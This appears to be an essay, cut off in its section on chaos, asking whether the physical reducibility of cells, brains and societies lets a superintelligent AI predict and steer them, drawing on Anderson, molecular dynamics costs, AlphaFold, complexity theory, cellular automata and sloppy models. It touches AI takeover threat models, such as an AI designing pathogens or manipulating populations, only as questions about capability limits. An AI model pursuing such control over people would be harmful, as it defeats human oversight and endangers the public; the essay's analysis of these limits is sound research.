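# Does reducibility to physics make biological and social systems controllable?

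## What is inferred from the claim that everything reduces to physics?

Cells, brains and societies consist of atoms, which obey laws that physicists have tested in great detail. *Reducibility to physics* is the claim that such systems contain nothing but physical parts obeying physical laws. Most working scientists accept it. People often infer from it that anyone who knows the laws and reasons well enough could work out in practice what a cell or a society will do, and then make it do something else. This inference matters in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect AI systems that reason far better than any person, and they disagree about how much power over bodies, economies and electorates such reasoning would bring.

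*Prediction* means stating in advance what a system will do, at a given level of detail and a given time ahead. *Steering*, or *control*, means acting on a system so that it ends up in a chosen state or range of states. Either can exist without the other. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot move the moon. A driver uses *feedback* to keep a car in its lane without forecasting gusts of wind. Feedback means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting it instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. A task is *tractable* if an agent could achieve it with data, computing power, time and physical means that it could realistically have.

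A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than the best humans across almost all cognitive tasks. A *threat model* is an account of how an AI, or people using one, could cause a catastrophe. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the world. Threat models and takeoff forecasts often rely on unstated assumptions about prediction and steering. For example, a threat model in which an AI designs a working pathogen without laboratory trials assumes that reasoning alone can get one far in biology.

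### Obeying the laws and following from them

The classic picture of perfect prediction comes from *Essay on probabilities* (1814). In it, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that can analyse all these data. For this intelligence, he wrote, "the future, as the past, would be present in its eyes". Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

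Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single comet and predicted it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. It did so within weeks of that date. Laplace thought the same regularity held everywhere, so that an air molecule's path is as fixed as a planet's and the two look different only because of our ignorance.

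Laplace's claim is about what physical laws determine. He did not think that people could exploit it without limit. He wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described, and he introduced that intelligence to explain probability, which he took to reflect partly our knowledge and partly our ignorance. His best example, the motion of the planets, involves no control. He remarked that nobody prayed for the planets to halt in their courses, because observation had soon shown that such prayers were futile.

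*More Is Different*, by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972), is the best-known statement of the argument that things can obey fundamental laws without being derivable from them in practice. Anderson accepted what he called the reductionist hypothesis, that our minds, our bodies and all the matter we know in any detail obey one set of fundamental laws. He rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis, that one can "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". He ordered the sciences from particle physics through chemistry and cell biology to psychology and the social sciences. The things each science studies obey the laws of the science before it, but each science has needed concepts that nobody obtained by extrapolating from a few particles.

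One of his examples is about the shape of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and the laws of quantum mechanics treat the pyramid and its inverted twin alike. The nitrogen slips back and forth through the base some 30 billion times a second, so neither form lasts. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape but is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts. Every sugar molecule that a living thing makes spirals in the same direction, while sugar that chemists synthesise under ordinary conditions is on average half left-handed and half right-handed. The laws permit both forms, so we can only learn which one life uses by looking. In *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, David Krakauer (2023) concludes that "'obey' and 'determine' are not synonyms": for molecules of this size, starting conditions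 explain what we find better than the laws of motion do.

Anderson's other main example is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone managed to do so. Ross McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a review of how wholes come to have properties that their parts lack, lists more recent cases of this difficulty. Biologists have had the complete human genome for over two decades and still struggle to say how differences in sequence produce differences in biology. A psychological profile of every member of a crowd is not enough to predict whether the crowd will turn violent.

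It is less clear how much this proves about a superintelligence. Thirty years is how long the physicists of one period took. A far better reasoner might have needed three years, or it might have needed just as many experiments and only thought faster between them. We cannot tell which from the history. Anderson showed that the constructionist hypothesis does not follow from the reductionist one, but how much of the reconstruction a much more capable mind could carry out is a separate, empirical question.

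A minority of philosophers rejects reducibility itself. *Greater than the parts* (2022) defines strong emergentism as the view that some high-level phenomena are irreducible to their constituents even in principle. *The strong emergence of molecular structure* (2020) examines Robin Hendry's case that the shape of a molecule is one such phenomenon, since the usual quantum explanations take the positions of the nuclei as given and do not derive them. This dispute seems to matter little for control, because a chemist who cannot derive the positions of the nuclei can still measure them and work from the measurements.

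### From physics to control in six steps

There is a partial precedent for taking the demon apart. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, split its powers of prediction into unlimited calculation, knowledge of the true equations and knowledge of the true starting state. Steering a real system within a real budget takes more than that. Written out in full, the inference from physics to control makes six claims about an agent, human or machine:

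1. It knows the laws that the system's parts obey.
2. It can afford the computing that it takes to work out what those laws imply.
3. It can measure the system's present state well enough.
4. It can get any missing facts without long experiments.
5. Its forecasts, or its feedback, are good enough to choose actions by.
6. Its actions reach the system and work as intended, even where the system includes people who notice and respond.

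Any of these claims can fail while the rest hold. The claim about laws is the best supported. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that modern physical theories specify where they apply, so physicists who have tested a theory within some range of energies can trust it throughout that range. In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Robert Laughlin and Pines write down the equation that covers air, water, rocks and people. It takes only a few lines and a handful of measured quantities, such as the charge and mass of the electron. They add that nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles, which is a problem for the claim about computing.

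An agent that cannot solve the exact equations has to use a simplified model, so the laws it works with are no longer exactly right. Frigg and colleagues show how much this can matter with a small example, in which *r* is the number of fish in a pond as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster with unlimited computing power believes that each week's value follows from the last by the rule *r* → 4*r*(1 − *r*). The true rule is slightly different, though over one week the two never disagree by more than about 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values, all consistent with the same initial observation, through both rules. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the forecaster was giving high probability to things that did not happen and low probability to what did. The example shows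 that a nearly correct model does not always give nearly correct forecasts. But it has only one variable, and its rule makes small differences grow very fast, so it does not show how often nearly correct models of real ecosystems or economies would fail this badly.

The last claim, about reach, is the easiest to overlook. Most of the others held for Clairaut and his comet, but he could not affect it. In human affairs, the obstacle is usually other people. An adviser may know exactly which policy would work but lack the votes to pass it, and someone who suspects manipulation may stop listening.

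The claims on the list partly substitute for one another, though, so an agent need not establish each one in order. Good feedback makes up for poor forecasts, and measurements make up for calculations that are too large to carry out. People have also controlled many things that they could not derive from underlying principles. Physicians, for example, vaccinated against smallpox for about a century before anyone discovered viruses. A failure at one step therefore breaks the argument *from physics* to control, but the agent may still gain control in another way, such as by trial and error or by using patterns in data.

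### Where the disagreements lie

Few people explicitly defend the whole inference. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) say that others often implicitly assume that if the world is as predictable as Laplace suggested, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit that regularity and excel at anything. They reject this assumption because many systems are chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially and make long-range forecasts unreliable, however intelligent the forecaster. They expect some aspects of human behaviour to be unpredictable for this reason, which would make people harder to manipulate.

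In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He expects slow experiments, missing data and human institutions, among other things, to limit a very capable AI at first, but less so as it finds ways around them. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

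Amodei's view of experiments set off an exchange in 2026 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Participants were debating whether he believes in superintelligence in the strong sense, and one quoted an interview in which he said of biology that "at some level, you just have to try things". A commenter asked what needing an experiment could mean, in principle, if our best model of the laws of physics would "fit on a postcard". On this view, experiments are necessary to determine the laws. After that, they only save computation, though often an enormous amount, and a strong reasoner could still get things right without them on the first try far more often than people do.

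Another participant replied that the laws describe how things develop but not where they start. Someone with enough computing power to deduce biology from physics would still have to know what a dog is before saying anything useful about dogs. This seems right, and it is the same point as Anderson's sugar example, on a larger scale. Physics allows for any number of animals that never existed, and a dog's genome runs to more than two billion letters, none of which the laws specify. Laughlin and Pines had gone further in 2000, arguing that a theorist "locked in a room with the system Hamiltonian", the expression that encodes the equation for a material, could not work out the rules of the material's large-scale behaviour without experiments, even with complete information about its ingredients.

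The postcard argument therefore fails to show that a superintelligence would need no observations. A weaker version survives, and participants in the thread moved towards it. One doubted that a superintelligence would solve biology by simulating "50-100kg lumps of atoms" from fundamental physics, and doubted equally that it would need anywhere near as many experiments as people do. Another granted that it would have to collect some data but thought human habits were a poor guide to how much. They still disagreed about how much data it would need, and physics alone does not settle that.

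Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the most alarming position. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They also appeal to the unity of physics in a page of their online supplement, *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, but there they use it to answer people who think a machine could never be truly intelligent, not to make the six-step inference. They compare these people to the vitalists, who held that living things work by something beyond ordinary matter. Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a product of living bodies, by purely chemical means in 1828, yet later in the century Lord Kelvin still thought the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that brains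 too consist of parts obeying the same laws as everything else, so engineers can probably build machines that do what brains do.

That is an argument for the possibility of machine intelligence, and it does not directly show that biological and social systems can be controlled. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that we know the physics of all the brain's atoms but few of the higher-level patterns that make it work, which is the gap Anderson described. They expect this ignorance to be temporary, as it was with the chemistry of life, and the history they cite counts in favour of that. But understanding in those cases came through a long series of experiments, so they provide little evidence about how far reasoning could have replaced experiments. Their argument about intelligence also has a working example, the human brain, whereas nobody can point to an agent that has steered a whole society,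 over decades, into a state it had chosen in detail.

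## Can a cell or a society be computed from physical laws?

An agent that knows the laws of physics still needs enough computing power to make a forecast from them. The most literal approach is to give a computer the position of every atom in a system and have it calculate where each one moves next. Nobody would try this for a society, but a few lines of arithmetic are enough to work out how much computing it would take for a small bacterium.

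### The price of one bacterium

The standard method, molecular dynamics, treats atoms roughly as balls joined by springs. The computer adds up the forces on each atom, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. The amount of computation required to simulate an hour of a cell's life depends on the number of atoms in the cell, the number of steps in the hour, and the amount of arithmetic per atom at each step.

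A small bacterium has about 10¹⁰ atoms. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (2023), Jan Stevens, Siewert Marrink and colleagues built a computer model of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome biologists have cut down to little more than it needs to live. The model represents over six billion atoms. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* has perhaps ten times as many.

Each step can last only about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because the fastest chemical bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds and the calculation becomes unstable if the steps are too long to follow them. Simulating an hour therefore takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps. Water has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so about 400 atoms lie within a nanometre of any given atom. Counting each pair once leaves 200 forces per atom. At five operations per force, which is a low estimate, each atom requires 10³ operations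 per step.

Multiplying the three gives about 4 × 10³¹ operations. For comparison, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that only very large training runs reached in 2026. Simulating one bacterium for one hour would take as many operations as 400,000 training runs of that size.

That gap is less than 19 doublings, so growth in computing power might one day close it. A worse problem is that the steps must run in order, because each starts from the positions the previous one produced. Extra processors can share the work within a step but cannot start later steps early. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research designed only for molecular dynamics, simulates roughly 100 microseconds of molecular time a day, on systems thousands of times smaller than a cell. At that pace, simulating an hour would take about 100,000 years.

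Even then the result would not be a living cell. Ordinary molecular dynamics does not let chemical bonds break or form, as they must in a living cell. To derive chemistry from the laws, the computer has to treat electrons by quantum mechanics, and the computation needed to do this exactly multiplies with every added particle. A classical description of ten particles is a list of 30 coordinates, but a quantum description needs a separate number for every possible combination of values those coordinates can take. If each coordinate can take just ten values, the ten electrons of a single water molecule need 10³⁰ numbers, and an eleventh electron would multiply that by a thousand. This is why Laughlin and Pines gave a limit of about ten particles.

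Chemists get around this limit with approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons in ordinary space instead of all their joint arrangements, and in its usual forms the computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. A quantum computer could store the full quantum state in a number of qubits that grows only in proportion to the number of particles. For most systems, though, it would still have to simulate the changes over time step by step.

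### What whole-cell models compute

Biologists who simulate whole cells do not start from atoms. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), by Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues, models JCVI-syn3A, a cell with 493 genes, by counting the copies of each protein, RNA message and small chemical. The program draws reaction times at random from the right probabilities when there are only a few copies of a molecule, and uses equations that treat the amounts as continuous when there are thousands. The simulated cell doubles in about the time the real one takes, a little under two hours, and its RNA messages last about as long as real ones. A later model from the same group, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2025), also tracks positions inside the cell as it copies its chromosome, grows and divides. Each run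 of this model takes days on a few graphics processors.

Thornburg and colleagues made this saving by using measurements. They took the cell's geometry from three-dimensional images of frozen cells and its reaction rates from laboratory work, rather than deriving from physics how fast any enzyme works. Their model also leaves out the shapes and movements of individual proteins, and no model can assign a reaction to a gene whose function is unknown. When Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues presented this cell's predecessor in 2016, they did not know what 149 of its 473 genes did, although biologists have since explained some of them.

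The minimal cell is also close to the easiest case. It has few proteins that switch other genes on and off, and it lives in a rich broth that hardly changes. A human cell has around 20,000 protein-coding genes and a great deal of regulation. So biologists can compute a simple cell's growth cycle at the level of molecule counts if they measure enough first, but this falls short of computing it from physical laws.

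### Predicting a protein's shape without folding it

Proteins provide a cleaner test, because people have tried both computing their folding from physics and using a shortcut. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can do. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Kresten Lindorff-Larsen, David Shaw and colleagues successfully simulated 12 proteins folding, atom by atom, for between 100 microseconds and a millisecond each. But the proteins were small, with at most 80 amino acids, and the team had picked them because they fold quickly.

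AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure without simulating how the protein folds over time (Jumper et al., *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). It searches databases for sequences from other organisms that are related to the protein's own. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change on one side of a contact favours a matching change on the other. A neural network combines these patterns to estimate which parts lie close together, refines the estimates repeatedly and outputs a position for every atom.

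In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that the organisers had withheld, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The network had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over about fifty years. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped considerably for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences.

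AlphaFold shows that one can learn the outcome of a physical process without running it. But its shortcut consists of patterns in experimental results, so it doesn't support the idea that a good enough reasoner could have skipped the experiments. AlphaFold is also built for a narrow problem, and predicting how a change in a gene affects a living cell calls for other models.

### What hardness theorems do and do not rule out

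Before AlphaFold, a mathematical result gave researchers reason to think that protein folding was out of reach. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is NP-complete in a simplified model, where the protein is a chain of two kinds of units on a cubic grid. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open, though most theorists expect that none exists.

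If they are right, no method finds the best fold quickly for *every* chain. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish whether the chains that exist in nature are hard. A protein that needed years to find its shape would be useless to a cell, so natural selection favours chains that fold easily. Similar care is needed in economics, where theorists have proved hardness results for finding an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone. If computers cannot find the equilibrium of some market, its traders probably cannot either. A forecaster should then stop assuming that the market reaches equilibrium, and what the traders do instead may be easy or hard to predict.

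Beliefs about hardness can also be wrong. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the conditions in a list, each about three true-or-false variables, can all be met at once. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time to solve 3-SAT with *n* variables must grow like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which one of the company's internal models discovered. In OpenAI's algorithm the exponent is a multiple of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

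OpenAI's method has had no practical effect so far. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of its two versions starts to improve on trying every possibility only at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow adds that the algorithm brings nothing new for other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. He also notes that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, although they have lost their support.

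A proof in the opposite direction came a month later. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers both add up products that take one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives some products a minus sign. Computers find determinants quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic proved that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of operations that grows only as a power of the table's size. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) points out that this proof also leaves P versus NP open, because ordinary computers can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, which leaves more room for shortcuts.

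In 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a fast method that approximates the permanent as closely as one likes for any table without negative numbers. A very good estimate can take far less computation than the exact answer, which someone who wants to steer a system seldom needs.

### Processes without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, made a broader argument in a series of papers in the 1980s, including *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). He treated a physical process as a computation that nature carries out. The process is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with less work than running every step. The orbit of an idealised planet around its sun is reducible, because an astronomer can use a formula to find the planet's position a million years from now without working out the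 positions in between. Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature and that they explain why scientists do so badly with complex systems.

Wolfram's examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, where a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes. There are 256 such lists, which he numbered 0 to 255.

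The case for irreducibility is strongest for Rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A general shortcut for Rule 110 would therefore be a shortcut for every program, and no method can even tell in every case whether a program will eventually stop. Again, this applies to all starting rows taken together, and some individual rows are trivial to predict. A row of white cells, for example, stays white forever.

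Rule 30 is more famous and less well understood. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black and both the cell and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. From a single black cell, this produces a triangle whose central column looks like a series of coin tosses. In 2019, Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about that column, namely whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell takes at least about *n* operations. The first billion cells do not repeat, and 500,025,038 of them are black, but neither fact proves anything about the rest.

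All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an enthusiasts' guide to the problem, but there are partial results. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column ever settles permanently on one colour, though nobody has ruled out a column that ends up alternating between black and white. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out small versions of one kind of shortcut by showing that a simple machine that reads the binary digits of *n*, starting from the last, and outputs the *n*th cell would need at least 8,191 internal states.

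The irreducibility of Rule 30, the standard example, is therefore still a conjecture, even though the rule fits in one sentence. Running the rule directly takes about *n*² cell updates to reach the *n*th cell, and the third prize question asks only whether at least *n* operations are necessary. A proof that they are would still allow a method that reaches the millionth cell in a million operations instead of a trillion. Wolfram compares the column with the digits of π, which look just as random. Until the 1990s people assumed that nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way.

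### Simple rules at a larger scale

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld accepted that some processes are irreducible and asked whether it matters. They observed that physicists rarely want every detail. Physicists usually *coarse-grain*, which means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only some large-scale features. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this on all 256 of Wolfram's rules.

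The procedure divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and translates each block into a single coarse symbol, which discards information. It then searches for a new rule that acts only on the coarse symbols. For every starting row, running the original rule for *N* steps and then translating must give exactly the same result as translating first and running the new rule for one step. If two rows have the same translation but later lead to different coarse results, that translation fails and the procedure tries another.

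Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is Rule 146, which produces a seemingly random pattern. Under this rule, a cell becomes black when it and both neighbours are black, when only its left neighbour is black, or when only its right neighbour is black. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black the step before.

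This can be checked by hand. Three adjacent cells can all be black only if the five cells above them were all black one step earlier. If the left cell of the three became black because only its left neighbour had been black, the five began black, white, white. The middle cell could then have become black only if the fourth cell was black. But the right cell's neighbourhood would then start with white, black, and Rule 146 turns such a cell white whatever comes next. If only the left cell's right neighbour had been black, the same contradiction appears one cell sooner. So all five were black. By the same reasoning, five black cells must come from seven, and seven from nine. A block of three is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were completely black at the start, which is Rule 128.

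Rule 128 can be predicted without simulation, because a block is black after *t* coarse steps if the 2*t* + 1 blocks centred on it were all black at the start. We can use this formula to work out whether a block will be black at any future coarse step, even though Rule 146 looks random in detail. But it covers little of the pattern, because black blocks quickly become rare. In a random starting row, one block in eight is black. After three steps of Rule 146 it is one in 512, and after six steps about one in 33,000. The coarse rule correctly predicts that large solid patches shrink and vanish, but it doesn't predict the intricate pattern that fills the rest of the picture.

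Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions, and they could not tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. For Rule 110, the only one of the 256 with a proof of universality, the predictable description they found is trivial. It records only whether a block shows the pattern white, black, white, black, white. That pattern can occur in a starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it, so the answer is "no" for every later row.

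The figure of 240 out of 256 therefore overstates how much anyone can predict. The experiment does show that a system can be irreducible in detail and still predictable at a larger scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld also construct a less trivial example, a system whose cells each carry a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone who cares only about the digits can predict them easily. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every cellular automaton has some coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. That leaves open whether the features that survive are ones anybody wants to know.

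In physics, the large-scale properties of a system are often predictable even when the behavior of its parts is not. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, use the example of the air in an office. It contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but pressure, volume and temperature follow a law taught in schools. Sornette and Osorio also cite a theorem that a dynamical system picked at random from all possible ones is almost certainly irreducible. But cells and economies were not picked at random, so the theorem gives little reason to think that they are irreducible.

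### Why many details do not matter

Physicists can explain why gases have simple large-scale laws. The best evidence on whether to expect such laws for a cell, whose parts are all different, comes from the Cornell physicist James Sethna and his colleagues, who study models they call *sloppy*.

A model of a biological process can have dozens of parameters, such as reaction rates, that nobody knows precisely. Sethna's group asks how much the model's predictions change when the parameters move away from their best values. For small moves, the change is approximately

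½(*λ*₁*d*₁² + *λ*₂*d*₂² + …),

where each *d* is the distance moved along one particular combination of parameters and *λ* is how sensitive the predictions are to it. In *Universally sloppy parameter sensitivities in systems biology models* (2007), Ryan Gutenkunst, Sethna and colleagues computed these sensitivities for 17 published models. In every one the values of *λ* were spread over an enormous range, typically a factor of more than a million. Since the distance enters as a square, one can move a thousand times further along the least sensitive combination than along the most sensitive before the predictions change equally. A few "stiff" combinations control nearly everything the model predicts. The rest can be badly wrong without doing harm.

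Benjamin Machta, Sethna and colleagues showed how this happens in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013). In one example, particles hop along a line, with a separate rate for each length of hop. Someone who watches a single hop can measure each rate. Someone who looks only after thousands of hops sees a bell-shaped cloud, whose shape depends on how many particles there are, how fast they drift and how fast they spread. Very different sets of hopping rates can give the same cloud, because the individual rates affect it only through those three quantities.

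An agent may therefore need far fewer numbers than the cell has parts to predict or steer it, and the stiff combinations of parameters show where an intervention would have the most effect. In 2014, Mark Transtrum and Peng Qiu used this approach to reduce a model of how cells respond to growth signals from 48 parameters to 12, and the smaller model still fitted the data.

But a parameter is sloppy only for particular predictions under particular conditions. A drug that blocks one reaction can make a previously unimportant rate decisive, and controlling a system involves intervening in new ways. Small details can matter too. Sickle-cell disease comes from a change to a single letter of DNA, so a description of the body that ignored single letters would leave out its cause. An agent has to learn which details it can ignore, and so far people have mostly learned this by comparing models with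 experiments.

### Are markets irreducible, and are complex systems beyond modelling?

Irreducibility has become an argument against fears of superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that nobody can predict irreducible systems both accurately and efficiently, and that social dynamics, market reactions to interventions and ecological cascades "all exhibit this property". On this argument, an AI that tried to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainties as human planners, even with more computing power.

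The reviewer gives no proof or reference, and it is hard to see where a proof could come from, because irreducibility is a property of a precisely stated rule and nobody has written down the rule of a market or a forest. Even for the central column of Rule 30, whose rule is completely known, mathematicians have not managed to prove irreducibility. The claim about society is surely true in one sense. Societies contain computers, so predicting everything that happens in a society would include predicting the output of every program its members run, and for some of those programs there is no shortcut. But economists can still predict whether a rent ceiling far below market rates will cause a shortage of flats, without forecasting a single tenant's search.

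Irreducibility also does not by itself rule out prediction or control. It limits the number of steps a forecaster can skip, but the forecaster can still take them faster than the real system does. A computer running Rule 110 at a billion steps a second stays ahead of a slower machine that follows the same rule. No general method predicts what an arbitrary computer program will do, yet programmers routinely make computers do what they want by choosing which programs to run and correcting them when they go wrong. The reviewer's better argument is that an AI would face markets and societies that respond to what it does. That argument is about other agents, so it would hold even if every market were perfectly reducible.

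In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that everything obeys the laws of physics but argue that human-level artificial intelligence is impossible, in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. They argue, roughly, that the only way to build such an intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how they behave. The brain is a complex system, and Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can ever build such a model of a complex system. They say they mean "impossible" mainly in the mathematical sense, and one of their examples is the lack of an exact formula for the motion of several bodies that attract one another.

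That example weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because Clairaut predicted the return of Halley's comet without such a formula. A proof that no formula of a certain kind exists does not rule out predictions good enough to use. They write that the very large number of causes at work in biology makes predictive models almost impossible, but they allow "important exceptions" for some features of single-gene diseases, infectious diseases and the action of antibiotics. Given such exceptions, each system and each question needs its own assessment. The sloppy models also weaken the inference that having many causes makes a process unpredictable, because a process can have dozens of causes while only a few combinations of them affect the outcome of interest.

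Landgrebe and Smith's premise about emulation looks weaker now than when their book appeared in 2023. AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure without modelling how it folds, and the Claude model that found a new algorithm for 3-SAT does not emulate a brain. Neither success amounts to general intelligence as they define it, which requires coping with the world about as well as people do, but both show that engineers can match or exceed what a natural process achieves without first modelling that process. Their claim about complete models is stronger. Nobody has a model that predicts everything a particular brain will do, and the difficulty of modelling even a cell with 493 genes suggests that nobody will soon. If the brain is chaotic, predicting its behaviour with such a model would also require knowing its present state very precisely.

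## How far ahead can chaotic systems be predicted?

Even an agent with a perfect model and unlimited computing power has to start its forecast from a measurement, and every measurement has some error. A small initial error often stays small, but in a *chaotic* system it grows exponentially, so two starting states that no instrument could tell apart soon lead to quite different outcomes.

### What better measurement buys

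Suppose the measured starting state is wrong by a small amount *δ*₀. After a time *t*, the forecast of a chaotic system is wrong by roughly

*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀ exp(*λt*).

The number *λ*, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the average rate at which small errors grow. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of *Δ*, we can set *δ*(*T*) equal to *Δ* and take logarithms to find how long the forecast stays usable:

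*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*₀).

When *Δ* is as large as the typical gap between two random states, the forecast is no better than the long-run average, and *T* is the system's *prediction horizon*.

In Frigg and colleagues' fish pond, each week's stock follows from the last by the rule *r* → 4*r*(1 − *r*). A small error doubles every week on average, so *λ* is ln 2 per week. A forecaster who knows the stock to within a thousandth of the pond's capacity, and can tolerate an error of a tenth, can predict it ln 100 / ln 2 weeks ahead, or about 6.6. Counting the fish a thousand times more accurately adds ten weeks, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten. This is what Heninger and Johnson mean when they say that better measurement of a chaotic system brings logarithmic returns.

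How far ahead a system can be predicted depends much more on the value of *λ* than on whether the system is chaotic. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but small errors in predicting them take around five million years to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so Laplace could treat the orbits as regular.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) uses a simplified game of pinball to argue that some predictions are beyond any intelligence. A ball rolls without friction among three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the next, and bounces off them perfectly. Two parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart hit a disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface is tilted at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles that difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. When they reach the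 next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* = 5 times as far apart as before.

An uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows by a factor of 5¹², to 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3, bounces.

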